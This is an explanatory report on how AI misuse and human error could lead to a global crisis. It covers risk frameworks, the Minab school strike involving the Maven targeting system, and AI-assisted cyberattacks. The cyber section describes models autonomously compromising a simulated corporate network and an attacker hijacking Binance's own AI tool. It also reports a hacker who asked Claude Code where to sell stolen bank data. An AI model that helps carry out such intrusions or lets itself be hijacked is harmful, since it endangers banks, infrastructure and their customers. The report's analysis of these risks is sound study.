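# How AI Misuse and Human Error Could Lead to a Global Crisis: Cases, Evidence and Scenarios

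## What a pathway to a global crisis is, and what makes one plausible

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write software, answer questions on almost any subject and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Researchers, public health experts and governments now study whether such systems could contribute to a global disaster. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), many AI researchers see the danger in people, nations or groups that use AI to destroy their adversaries. Popular accounts usually describe a machine that turns on its makers instead.

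Some people use capable AI systems maliciously, while others make mistakes with them or trust them more than they should. No global disaster centred on AI has happened yet, so researchers can't study one directly, but they can break a proposed disaster into parts and examine each one.

### The size of the harm

A large-scale crisis causes roughly 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in losses, or the loss of essential services in several countries. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reserves the word "catastrophic" for harm on the order of several million deaths, or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. The COVID-19 pandemic meets both definitions, and societies recovered from it.

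An existential catastrophe is human extinction, irreversible societal collapse, or a permanent loss of human influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that even a terrible crisis could fall far short of this. An event that killed billions of people would not be extinction if others survived. People live scattered across the planet, some depend on modern infrastructure far less than others, and survivors adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the last survivors. Anyone who predicts permanent collapse has to explain why society would never recover, since one that has not recovered after fifty years may still recover after a hundred. People could also lose influence permanently without any disaster, by handing one decision after another to automated systems until they had no realistic way to take them back.

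### Steps and barriers

A pathway is a chain of events from a first cause to a crisis, in which each step needs its own evidence. For example, the first cause could be an AI system making a bad decision at an electricity company, or an intruder using an AI system to cause a fault there. The real-world effect is a blackout in one region. The harm spreads when phone networks lose power, which disrupts the deliveries, payments and hospitals that rely on them. Intervention fails if repair crews cannot coordinate without phones, and recovery fails if the region never regains what it lost.

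Sienicki and Sienicki build their analysis on chains of this kind, and their main rule is that every link needs a separate argument. If an AI model does very well on a test of hacking skill, for example, the result is evidence about the first cause. Other people would need other data to determine whether the same model could get into a real company's network, whether a fault there would spread, and how fast engineers would contain it. Even good evidence about a single step has limits. Sienicki and Sienicki cite a 2010 study by Buldyrev and colleagues, who found in a mathematical model that networks which depend on one another can be more vulnerable together than apart. To apply that model to an actual power grid, an engineer would need to know the grid's connections and backups.

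A barrier is anything that can stop a pathway between two steps, such as a safeguard, a check by a person or an emergency response. A strong barrier can block a pathway even when the steps before and after it seem credible. According to ABC News, researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, concluded in a 2025 report that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons because command and control systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if AI models entered the chain of decisions or gained unauthorised access.

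The number of barriers is a poor guide to safety, because barriers that depend on the same thing can fail together. Three emergency systems that all draw power from the same substation, for example, would all fail in a blackout. To show that a pathway is plausible, one has to explain why each relevant barrier would fail under the same conditions that started the trouble.

Sienicki and Sienicki test nothing themselves and estimate no probabilities. They accept that real events can skip steps or take several at once, and that a single act could do enormous direct damage without a cascade. Their account is most useful for finding gaps in an argument.

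Chin, who works on AI standards, has mapped six risks often discussed in the literature: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control over AI; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. Each map runs from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the weapons map, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous capabilities, the event is a release, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

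Chin also describes the six risks along seven dimensions:

- intent: whether anyone means to do harm;
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful;
- entity: whether people, AI systems or both together are the source;
- polarity: whether one agent acts or several interact;
- linearity: whether causes run in a straight line or feed back on each other;
- reach: whether the harm stays with those who took part;
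- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a knock-on one, such as political instability after mass unemployment.

The labels help in choosing a remedy. For example, intentional harm calls for checks on customers, and unintentional harm calls for careful study of past failures. Assigning the labels takes judgement, though, and some of Chin's are debatable. Chin classes the reach of weapons risk as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved, which does not easily fit an attack on a city.

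### Misuse, error and overconfidence

Misuse means using an AI system with the intent to cause harm, even if the system works exactly as its makers designed it. The quantity to measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other tools they have. A dangerous answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of uplift if the same answer is in a library book.

Error is a mistake by people or systems that leads to harm nobody intended. Overconfidence is trusting a system, a plan or one's own judgement more than the evidence supports. One common form is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checks one would otherwise make.

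The three readily combine. Imagine that a hoaxer uses AI to forge an evacuation order for a coastal town. Software at the local radio station classes the message as genuine, and the duty editor, who has never seen the software fail, broadcasts it without phoning the authorities. Police then close the wrong road, and an ambulance gets stuck in traffic. The hoaxer acted with malice and the police made an error, but the editor could have prevented the harm with one phone call. Overconfidence often leads people to skip an available check in this way. Error and overconfidence can also combine without malice. In the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the matters at issue are outdated intelligence and trust in an AI targeting system.

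Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks differently, by what causes them, because different causes call for different defences. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Risk area | What happens | What drives it |
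|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | Incentives, culture and the like |

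In this scheme, "knowingly" covers any cause of harm that lies within the AI system or its training, even a bias that the system could never put into words. A mistake, by contrast, comes from outside circumstances. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line without knowing that it needs maintenance. They also say that the four areas overlap and leave gaps.

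The DeepMind researchers expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They reason that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well against mistakes because no adversary is causing them. Those practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they should work about as well on AI. The researchers concede that such harm is rare partly because they count harm as severe only if it is significant to humanity as a whole. They also recommend making AI systems more capable, checking their actions automatically, releasing them gradually, and keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes.

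This reasoning is weakest for military use. Armed forces face adversaries who try to deceive their systems and rush their decisions, and the stakes are extreme. A mistake can also provoke a deliberate response, so the harm no longer depends on the size of the original mistake. The reasoning is also weaker for a crisis of 100,000 deaths than for harm to all of humanity, because smaller disasters from human mistakes are less rare.

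### Possible, plausible and probable

An event is possible if nothing rules it out, which is a very low standard. A pathway is plausible if every step is consistent with what is known, even if no one can estimate the pathway's probability. Calling an event probable is a claim about its likelihood, and people can check that claim only if the event is defined and has a date.

Different methods support different claims. A scenario is a detailed account of one way events could unfold, written to examine that possibility and not necessarily to predict it. A pre-mortem is an exercise that assumes a failure has happened and asks what caused it. Both can show whether a pathway is coherent. A forecast is a stated probability for a defined event by a defined date. A risk model is a calculation that splits a pathway into steps and gives each a probability or a size. People can easily confuse these kinds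 of claims, especially when a scenario is vivid.

In October 2026, a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* published three years of work on global threats to health. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the commission listed 17 threats, each of which it expects to take at least a billion years of healthy life by 2100. COVID-19 took about half a billion. The commission's co-chair, Natalia Kanem, spoke of a "non-zero" risk of human extinction this century from two of the threats, the malicious use of AI and nuclear war that leads to global famine. The commission left out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, which could also cause extinction in theory, because it considered them too unlikely to matter before 2100.

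The commission's "non-zero" is a weak claim, since the risk from asteroids is also non-zero. The figures behind it are more informative, and come from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, for the odds of catastrophe by 2100. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction through AI at 0.4%, and the AI specialists put it at 3%. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) includes a statement that the likelihood of both dangers "remains low".

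The two groups answered the same question, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than seven, which is a reason not to rely on either. Both estimates also date from 2022, and AI has changed a great deal since then. Anderson notes that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. All these figures are for extinction, not for a large-scale crisis, which would require far less harm.

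### The arithmetic of chains

Suppose a pathway has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the step before it has happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Adding a step can only lower the pathway's probability or leave it unchanged, but readers tend to miss this because detail makes a story more convincing. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

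Suppose there are ten independent pathways like this one, each with a 31 in 32 chance of not happening. The chance that none happens is (31/32)^10, or about 73%, which leaves about a 27% chance that at least one does. A critic could therefore correctly judge each pathway unlikely and still badly underestimate their combined risk.

Both results are very sensitive to the starting figure:

| Chance of each step | One chain of five steps | At least one of ten such chains |
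|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 3% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 55% |

No expert can tell whether a step that has never happened has a 40% or a 60% chance of happening. A single confident probability for a whole pathway is therefore suspect, whether it is high or low.

Multiplying the average chances of each step is even more misleading when the steps share a cause. Suppose a country is calm half the time, and each of the five steps then has a 10% chance. The other half of the time it is at war, with tired staff and bad communications, and each step has a 90% chance. Each step averages 50%, so simple multiplication gives the whole chain about a 3% chance. But the chain has a 59% chance in wartime and almost none in peace, which averages to about 30%, roughly ten times as high. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of each step given that the earlier steps have already happened.

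A shared cause across separate pathways has the opposite effect, lowering the chance that at least one disaster happens. If the ten chains were so closely linked that they all happened together or not at all, that chance would fall from 27% back to 3%, but any disaster would then mean all ten at once.

Existential claims need one more multiplication. Sienicki and Sienicki write the probability of an existential catastrophe as

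P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

where C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe and Q is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent loss if C happens. The last term covers a gradual loss of human influence with no such catastrophe. If C had a 3% chance and humanity would pull through 99 times in 100, the first term would come to 0.03%. These are invented inputs, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no real ones. Their formula does make clear that someone can expect a catastrophe and still think extinction very unlikely.

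### The dispute of autumn 2026

The argument over whether such scenarios deserve attention intensified in September 2026, after several AI executives endorsed slower development for safety reasons. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the arguments for doomsday "don't really hold water". He called them "sci-fi" and said they appeal to the leading AI companies because they help with recruitment.

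Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic believing that it and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly. Shortly afterwards, Coxon admitted in a post quoted by ABC News that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity.

The companies' motives for telling a story have no bearing on whether its steps hold, though Guerrero-Saade may well be right about those motives. Coxon's admission is the more serious problem for those who raise the alarm, because nobody can check a pathway that its believers cannot spell out. Sienicki and Sienicki agree with the critics that stories about future AI often go beyond the evidence. They reply that researchers have studied some of the mechanisms in those stories, such as the spread of failures between networks, independently of science fiction.

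Coxon was talking about the end of humanity, which is the hardest case to make. A large-scale crisis requires fewer steps, since it doesn't require that humanity never recover, and there are already real events to examine for the early steps.

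## The Minab school strike: outdated intelligence and trust in an AI targeting system

On the morning of Saturday, 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran. It was a school day. When news came at about 9:40 that bombs were falling on Tehran, staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a southern city near the Strait of Hormuz, began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. More than a hundred children were still there when missiles destroyed the building.

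The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously and described a mistake that had developed over years.

### The dead

The most detailed count comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm in war. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), Airwars identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults. The adults included 26 school staff and five parents, each of whom lost at least one child. Airwars estimates the full toll at 157 to 168.

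According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children. Iranian state media soon reported 168 dead, although the US broadcaster KEYT says they reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults, 182 people in total. American reports vary too, with *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) giving 156 and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) giving about 180.

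The blast left many bodies unrecognisable. Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out. The number 168 also became a political symbol. Iran's footballers arrived at the World Cup wearing "#168" pins, and its negotiators called their team "Minab 168".

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that a wall separating the school from the base was built between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates their separate entrances to 2015 or early 2016 and shows an outdoor play area by 2017. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted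 walls and a football pitch.

US military databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility. A Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which cites officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, gives the fullest account of why. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation at length. Erfan's newsletter is partisan, and the headline overstates the findings, since the officials blamed old intelligence and staff cuts as well as reliance on AI.

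One American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but that tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays Los Angeles Times reporting that the official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and a government auditor had warned of deficiencies in 2020. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting the entry. A US official told the Associated Press that, as a result, the people who developed the target did not know it was a school.

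Old records are common in military intelligence. US intelligence officers are supposed to verify old target data against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Yet The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used for Minab was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the pitch and the painted walls were already there, and a close look at it might have been enough to show that the site was a school.

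Several other barriers could have stopped the strike:

- **Target vetting.** This step tests the intelligence behind a proposed target, but US doctrine makes it optional. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, reviewed targets before the war. Whether it also ordered vetting is unclear. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.
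- **The civilian harm team.** Centcom had cut this team from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.
- **The no-strike list.** The Pentagon keeps a list of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in the office that was updating it, told the Associated Press that the list was known to be out of date and that staff cuts ended the work.
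- **Warnings to commanders.** CNN's sources said that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays the claim.

CNN's claim is the most damaging of these. If it is accurate, commanders went ahead knowing that some of their records were unreliable, even if nobody had warned them about this building.

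### What Maven did

Maven Smart System is software that brings military intelligence together on one map. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017, and its main contractor is the American data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains how it works. In 2024, Centcom's version drew on 179 sources of data. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone footage and put a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select one, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack in the same program. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

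Maven also includes a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. During the Iran war this was Anthropic's Claude. Such models let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and can search thousands of detections for patterns over time.

According to Bloomberg's sources, as reported by EconoTimes, Maven included the Minab school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, while the school was still listed in military records as an IRGC facility. Some Centcom staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it flagged nothing at Minab.

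Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

The new function suggests that an automatic check was feasible before the war, but it doesn't show that Palantir had promised one. The more basic problem is that some users believed the software performed a check that Palantir considered someone else's job, so they had less reason to do it themselves.

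### Automation bias in experiments

Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias. People make an error of commission when they follow bad advice from a machine, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Staff who assumed a target was valid because the system had not flagged it would have made an error of omission.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both in an experiment published in 1999. Students had to watch gauges and respond to certain events in a simulated flight task. Some worked unaided, and others had a highly but not perfectly reliable computer that alerted them to events. Everyone could see the gauges, which were always accurate. When the computer failed to give an alert, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, while those without it responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time.

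Experts are vulnerable as well. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
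|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have encouraged trust in the later ones, as months of good results from a targeting system could.

The two experiments make the officials' account believable because they show that people can miss a problem when a usually reliable machine doesn't flag it, even with accurate information in front of them. But neither experiment involved officers choosing targets, and neither can prove that automation bias caused the Minab strike.

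### One target every 86 seconds

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of about one every 86 seconds. According to CSIS, this was ten times what was possible before the system existed.

The time for human checking shrank. Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. But no officer had to judge a target in 86 seconds, because many people worked at once and staff can prepare targets before a war starts.

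CSIS also cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which an army unit with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If a proper check of one target takes an hour, a thousand targets need 1,000 hours of work, which is half an hour each for 2,000 people and 50 hours each for 20. Specialists face the same shortage of time. If Centcom's one remaining civilian harm officer had spent ten minutes on each target, the first day's list would have taken a week without sleep. The original team of ten could have finished the list in about 17 hours.

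According to CSIS, Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That is true only if commanders use some of the saved time for checks. They can also use it to strike more targets, and public boasts about the war have been about the number of strikes. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning* that the military "accomplished more than twice as much per day of strikes" as in earlier conflicts of this scale.

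Striking more targets per day leads to more mistakes per day, even if accuracy stays the same. If 999 of every 1,000 targets were correct, a military would average one mistake every ten days at 100 targets a day, and one every day at 1,000. US and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month, according to O'Connor, which at this hypothetical rate would mean 13 mistakes. A force that strikes ten times as fast therefore has to cut its error rate to a tenth to keep the daily number of mistakes from rising.

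The speed was probably not worth this risk. By July, Centcom's commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### How much of the blame belongs to AI

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October 2026 that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person made the final decision. This was his personal assessment, not a finding from the investigation, but Bloomberg also describes Maven as one input to a human decision.

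Petraeus is probably right, but a human decision is a strong safeguard only if the person has an independent way to notice a mistake. An officer who approves a target using the same false record as the software adds little protection.

Published accounts differ on what the AI contributed. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Oman Observer reports that Claude does not directly create targets. Claude would have contributed more to the mistake by proposing the school as a target than by summarising information about it.

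There are good reasons to think AI mattered little. The false label was older than the war plan, and human reviewers had repeatedly failed to correct it. Militaries also made terrible mistakes before they had AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

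Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor in an interview that past civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies current military tasks. In some cases, AI may also set off the events that lead to civilian casualties. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected the claim. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven has reduced civilian harm.

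On present evidence, the Minab error began with people and an old database. Maven then helped turn that error into a strike so quickly that people had little time to catch it. It is unknown whether the school would have survived a slower campaign. The available testimony is also incomplete and may be biased, since anonymous officials may want to protect themselves or their commanders, and Palantir has an interest in defending its product.

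Even the word "error" can be challenged, because the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian object. The officials described carelessness, some of it severe, but none suggested that the people who chose the target knew it was a school.

The Pentagon's report could resolve some of this. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described a preliminary finding of US responsibility in March. Investigators sent their findings to Centcom in April, and in May its commander said that the inquiry was "coming to an end". Lawmakers demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg learned that officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November to release them. The report was still secret on 26 November.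 After a mistaken US strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained what had happened in less than a month.

### What a wider crisis would have needed

Minab was a local disaster. A large-scale crisis of 100,000 deaths would be more than 600 times as deadly. For similar mistakes alone to kill that many people in the first month, strikes on about one in 20 of the 13,000 targets would have had to be as deadly as Minab, and there is no evidence of anything close to that.

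Escalation is a more credible route to a global crisis. Iran would have had to respond to the school strike with an attack it would not otherwise have made. That attack would have had to draw in other countries or disable something they depended on, and diplomacy would have had to fail to contain the conflict.

Some of these later events did occur. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in November, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade. A long closure of such an important oil route could do as much economic damage as a large-scale crisis. But these are consequences of the war as a whole, and nobody has shown that the school strike caused them. The first day's attacks also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which gave the government a far stronger motive to retaliate than the school strike did. Iran's public use of Minab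 shows that the strike had propaganda value, but it does not show that the strike changed any military decision.

There is better evidence that the same kind of mistake could happen again. The problem of unconnected databases extends beyond Minab, and The Decoder reports that some US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. CNN's sources also said that Centcom let investigators interview only a few officers, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have learned from the interviews. Palantir's new check should help, unless staff come to rely on it as they did on the old system. Google DeepMind's researchers expect ordinary safety practices to keep severe AI mistakes rare, but before the Minab strike people had cut back, neglected or possibly skipped several such practices.

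A mistake like this would be more dangerous in a conflict with a nuclear-armed state, whose leaders might take it for a deliberate attack. It may also be less likely there. According to Oman Observer, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the target data, had long given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. Its records on nuclear-armed rivals may therefore be more current than the one that listed a school as a naval base.

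## A cyberattack on banks, power or water: the disaster AI companies rehearse

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by the American news site Axios on 9 October, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months, that is, by October 2027 at the latest.

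An OpenAI spokesperson said that its scenarios "are not treated as inevitable" and help the company prepare for a variety of circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment. But Curi found that many leading AI researchers and executives consider a major incident inevitable.

The exercises are mostly about politics. Planners assume that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly after a disaster, and that they would struggle because the economy now depends heavily on the construction of AI infrastructure and anyone can already download capable open-weight models, which no company can recall. Much of the practical work is briefing members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes an earlier, more operational exercise in which US officials, AI companies and security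 firms practised responding to a cyberattack involving a critical AI system.

The insiders' expectation is too vague to be a forecast, because Curi doesn't define a "major event" or give probabilities. One insider may have had a national blackout in mind and another a week of disruption at one bank. How plausible their expectation is depends on three conditions. Someone must be able to break into important systems. That person must also want to do damage, or an AI agent must do it by accident. The damage must spread beyond the first victim faster than people can repair it.

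### Breaking into a simulated company

The best evidence on capability is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must plan an attack, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the institute spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The institute had planted a weak route in its earlier ranges for models to find, but did not do so in Zero Energy.

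| Model | Range | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones, an easier range | 3 of 10 | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | none | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in 12 runs make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely, though they don't prove that it would always succeed. If every company's network resembled Zero Energy, an attacker could attempt attacks on a thousand of them for $168,000.

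Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes important differences between this network and real ones. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team watching. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a competent team time to notice the intrusion and respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold, so the test is weak evidence about whether they could break in from outside.

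The effects of other test conditions are less clear. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access, which probably made their task harder. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skill, but a company's defenders could push the success rate below the test result.

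The test also left out banks, power stations and waterworks. An intruder who controls a water company's office computers still has to reach the equipment that treats the water and get past its safeguards. A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, "Elite".

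AI models' cyber capabilities have improved faster than the institute expected. It tracks how long a security task models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, which is nearly a threefold increase in a year. Three months later it cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. Newer models then beat that projection too.

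The institute, known as AISI, ran its test with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI places a model in its "Critical" category if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. Thesis9 reports that the company put GPT-6.2 Astra in that category and released it with tighter restrictions, keeping a more permissive version for approved security specialists.

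Those restrictions are a real barrier, but probably a temporary one for this level of skill. In 2025 the best open-weight models were six to 10 months behind the leading ones in the AI Security Institute's internal cyber tests, and the gap later narrowed. With a lag of six to 10 months, freely available models would match GPT-6.2 Astra's ability between May and September 2027. These dates are only a rough guide, because the institute has warned that its earlier comparisons can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps. If they are about right, companies that run essential services have less than a year to prepare for attackers who can use this ability without safeguards.

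### Thieves and saboteurs

Attackers already use AI against banks. Between late September and early October 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI-powered tools to breach several South Korean financial institutions, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The hacker allegedly used Chinese-made models to help steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, and asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it.

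Most of this account comes from the American security company CrowdStrike. Its investigators found personal details in the attacker's sessions with AI coding tools (The Straits Times, *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China*, 2026), but they could not confirm that the 26-year-old suspect was responsible (Stanciuc, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, 2026). If one person did carry out the campaign, AI may have done work that would once have required a team.

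CrowdStrike itself gives a mixed answer on how much AI mattered, which Moon (2026) sums up in the headline *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*. The NCSC is more sceptical. In November it reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but said that the weaknesses behind them were not new and that the attackers' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that AI makes attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, and so leaves organisations that neglect basic security less room for error.

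The NCSC's view fits the South Korean evidence, but AI can still help attackers break into many more systems, even when each break-in is ordinary. A burglar who tries ten doors in a night will miss most of the unlocked ones in a city, while a burglar who can try every door will find them all without knowing how to pick a lock.

The same argument arose after a far bigger theft. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, much of it old-fashioned deception, and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element was the use of this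 tool, which belonged to Binance, and Segal saw no other step that had required AI.

If Segal is right, the Binance case suggests that AI gives attackers a new target, but it is poor evidence that AI makes them more skilful. A bank, power company or other business that lets an AI tool act on its behalf has to protect the tool as carefully as a senior employee's account.

Both cases involved theft, and thieves want the financial system to keep working so they can spend what they steal. A blackout or a collapse of payments needs an attacker who gains from destruction, such as a country at war or a terrorist group, or an extortionist who miscalculates. According to the summary of NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally. If that is right, most of the new danger comes from people and governments who already wanted to cause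 destruction but could rarely or never do so. The title of another NCSC publication, *Cyber chief* (2026), warns of AI-powered attacks on critical British infrastructure within two years.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

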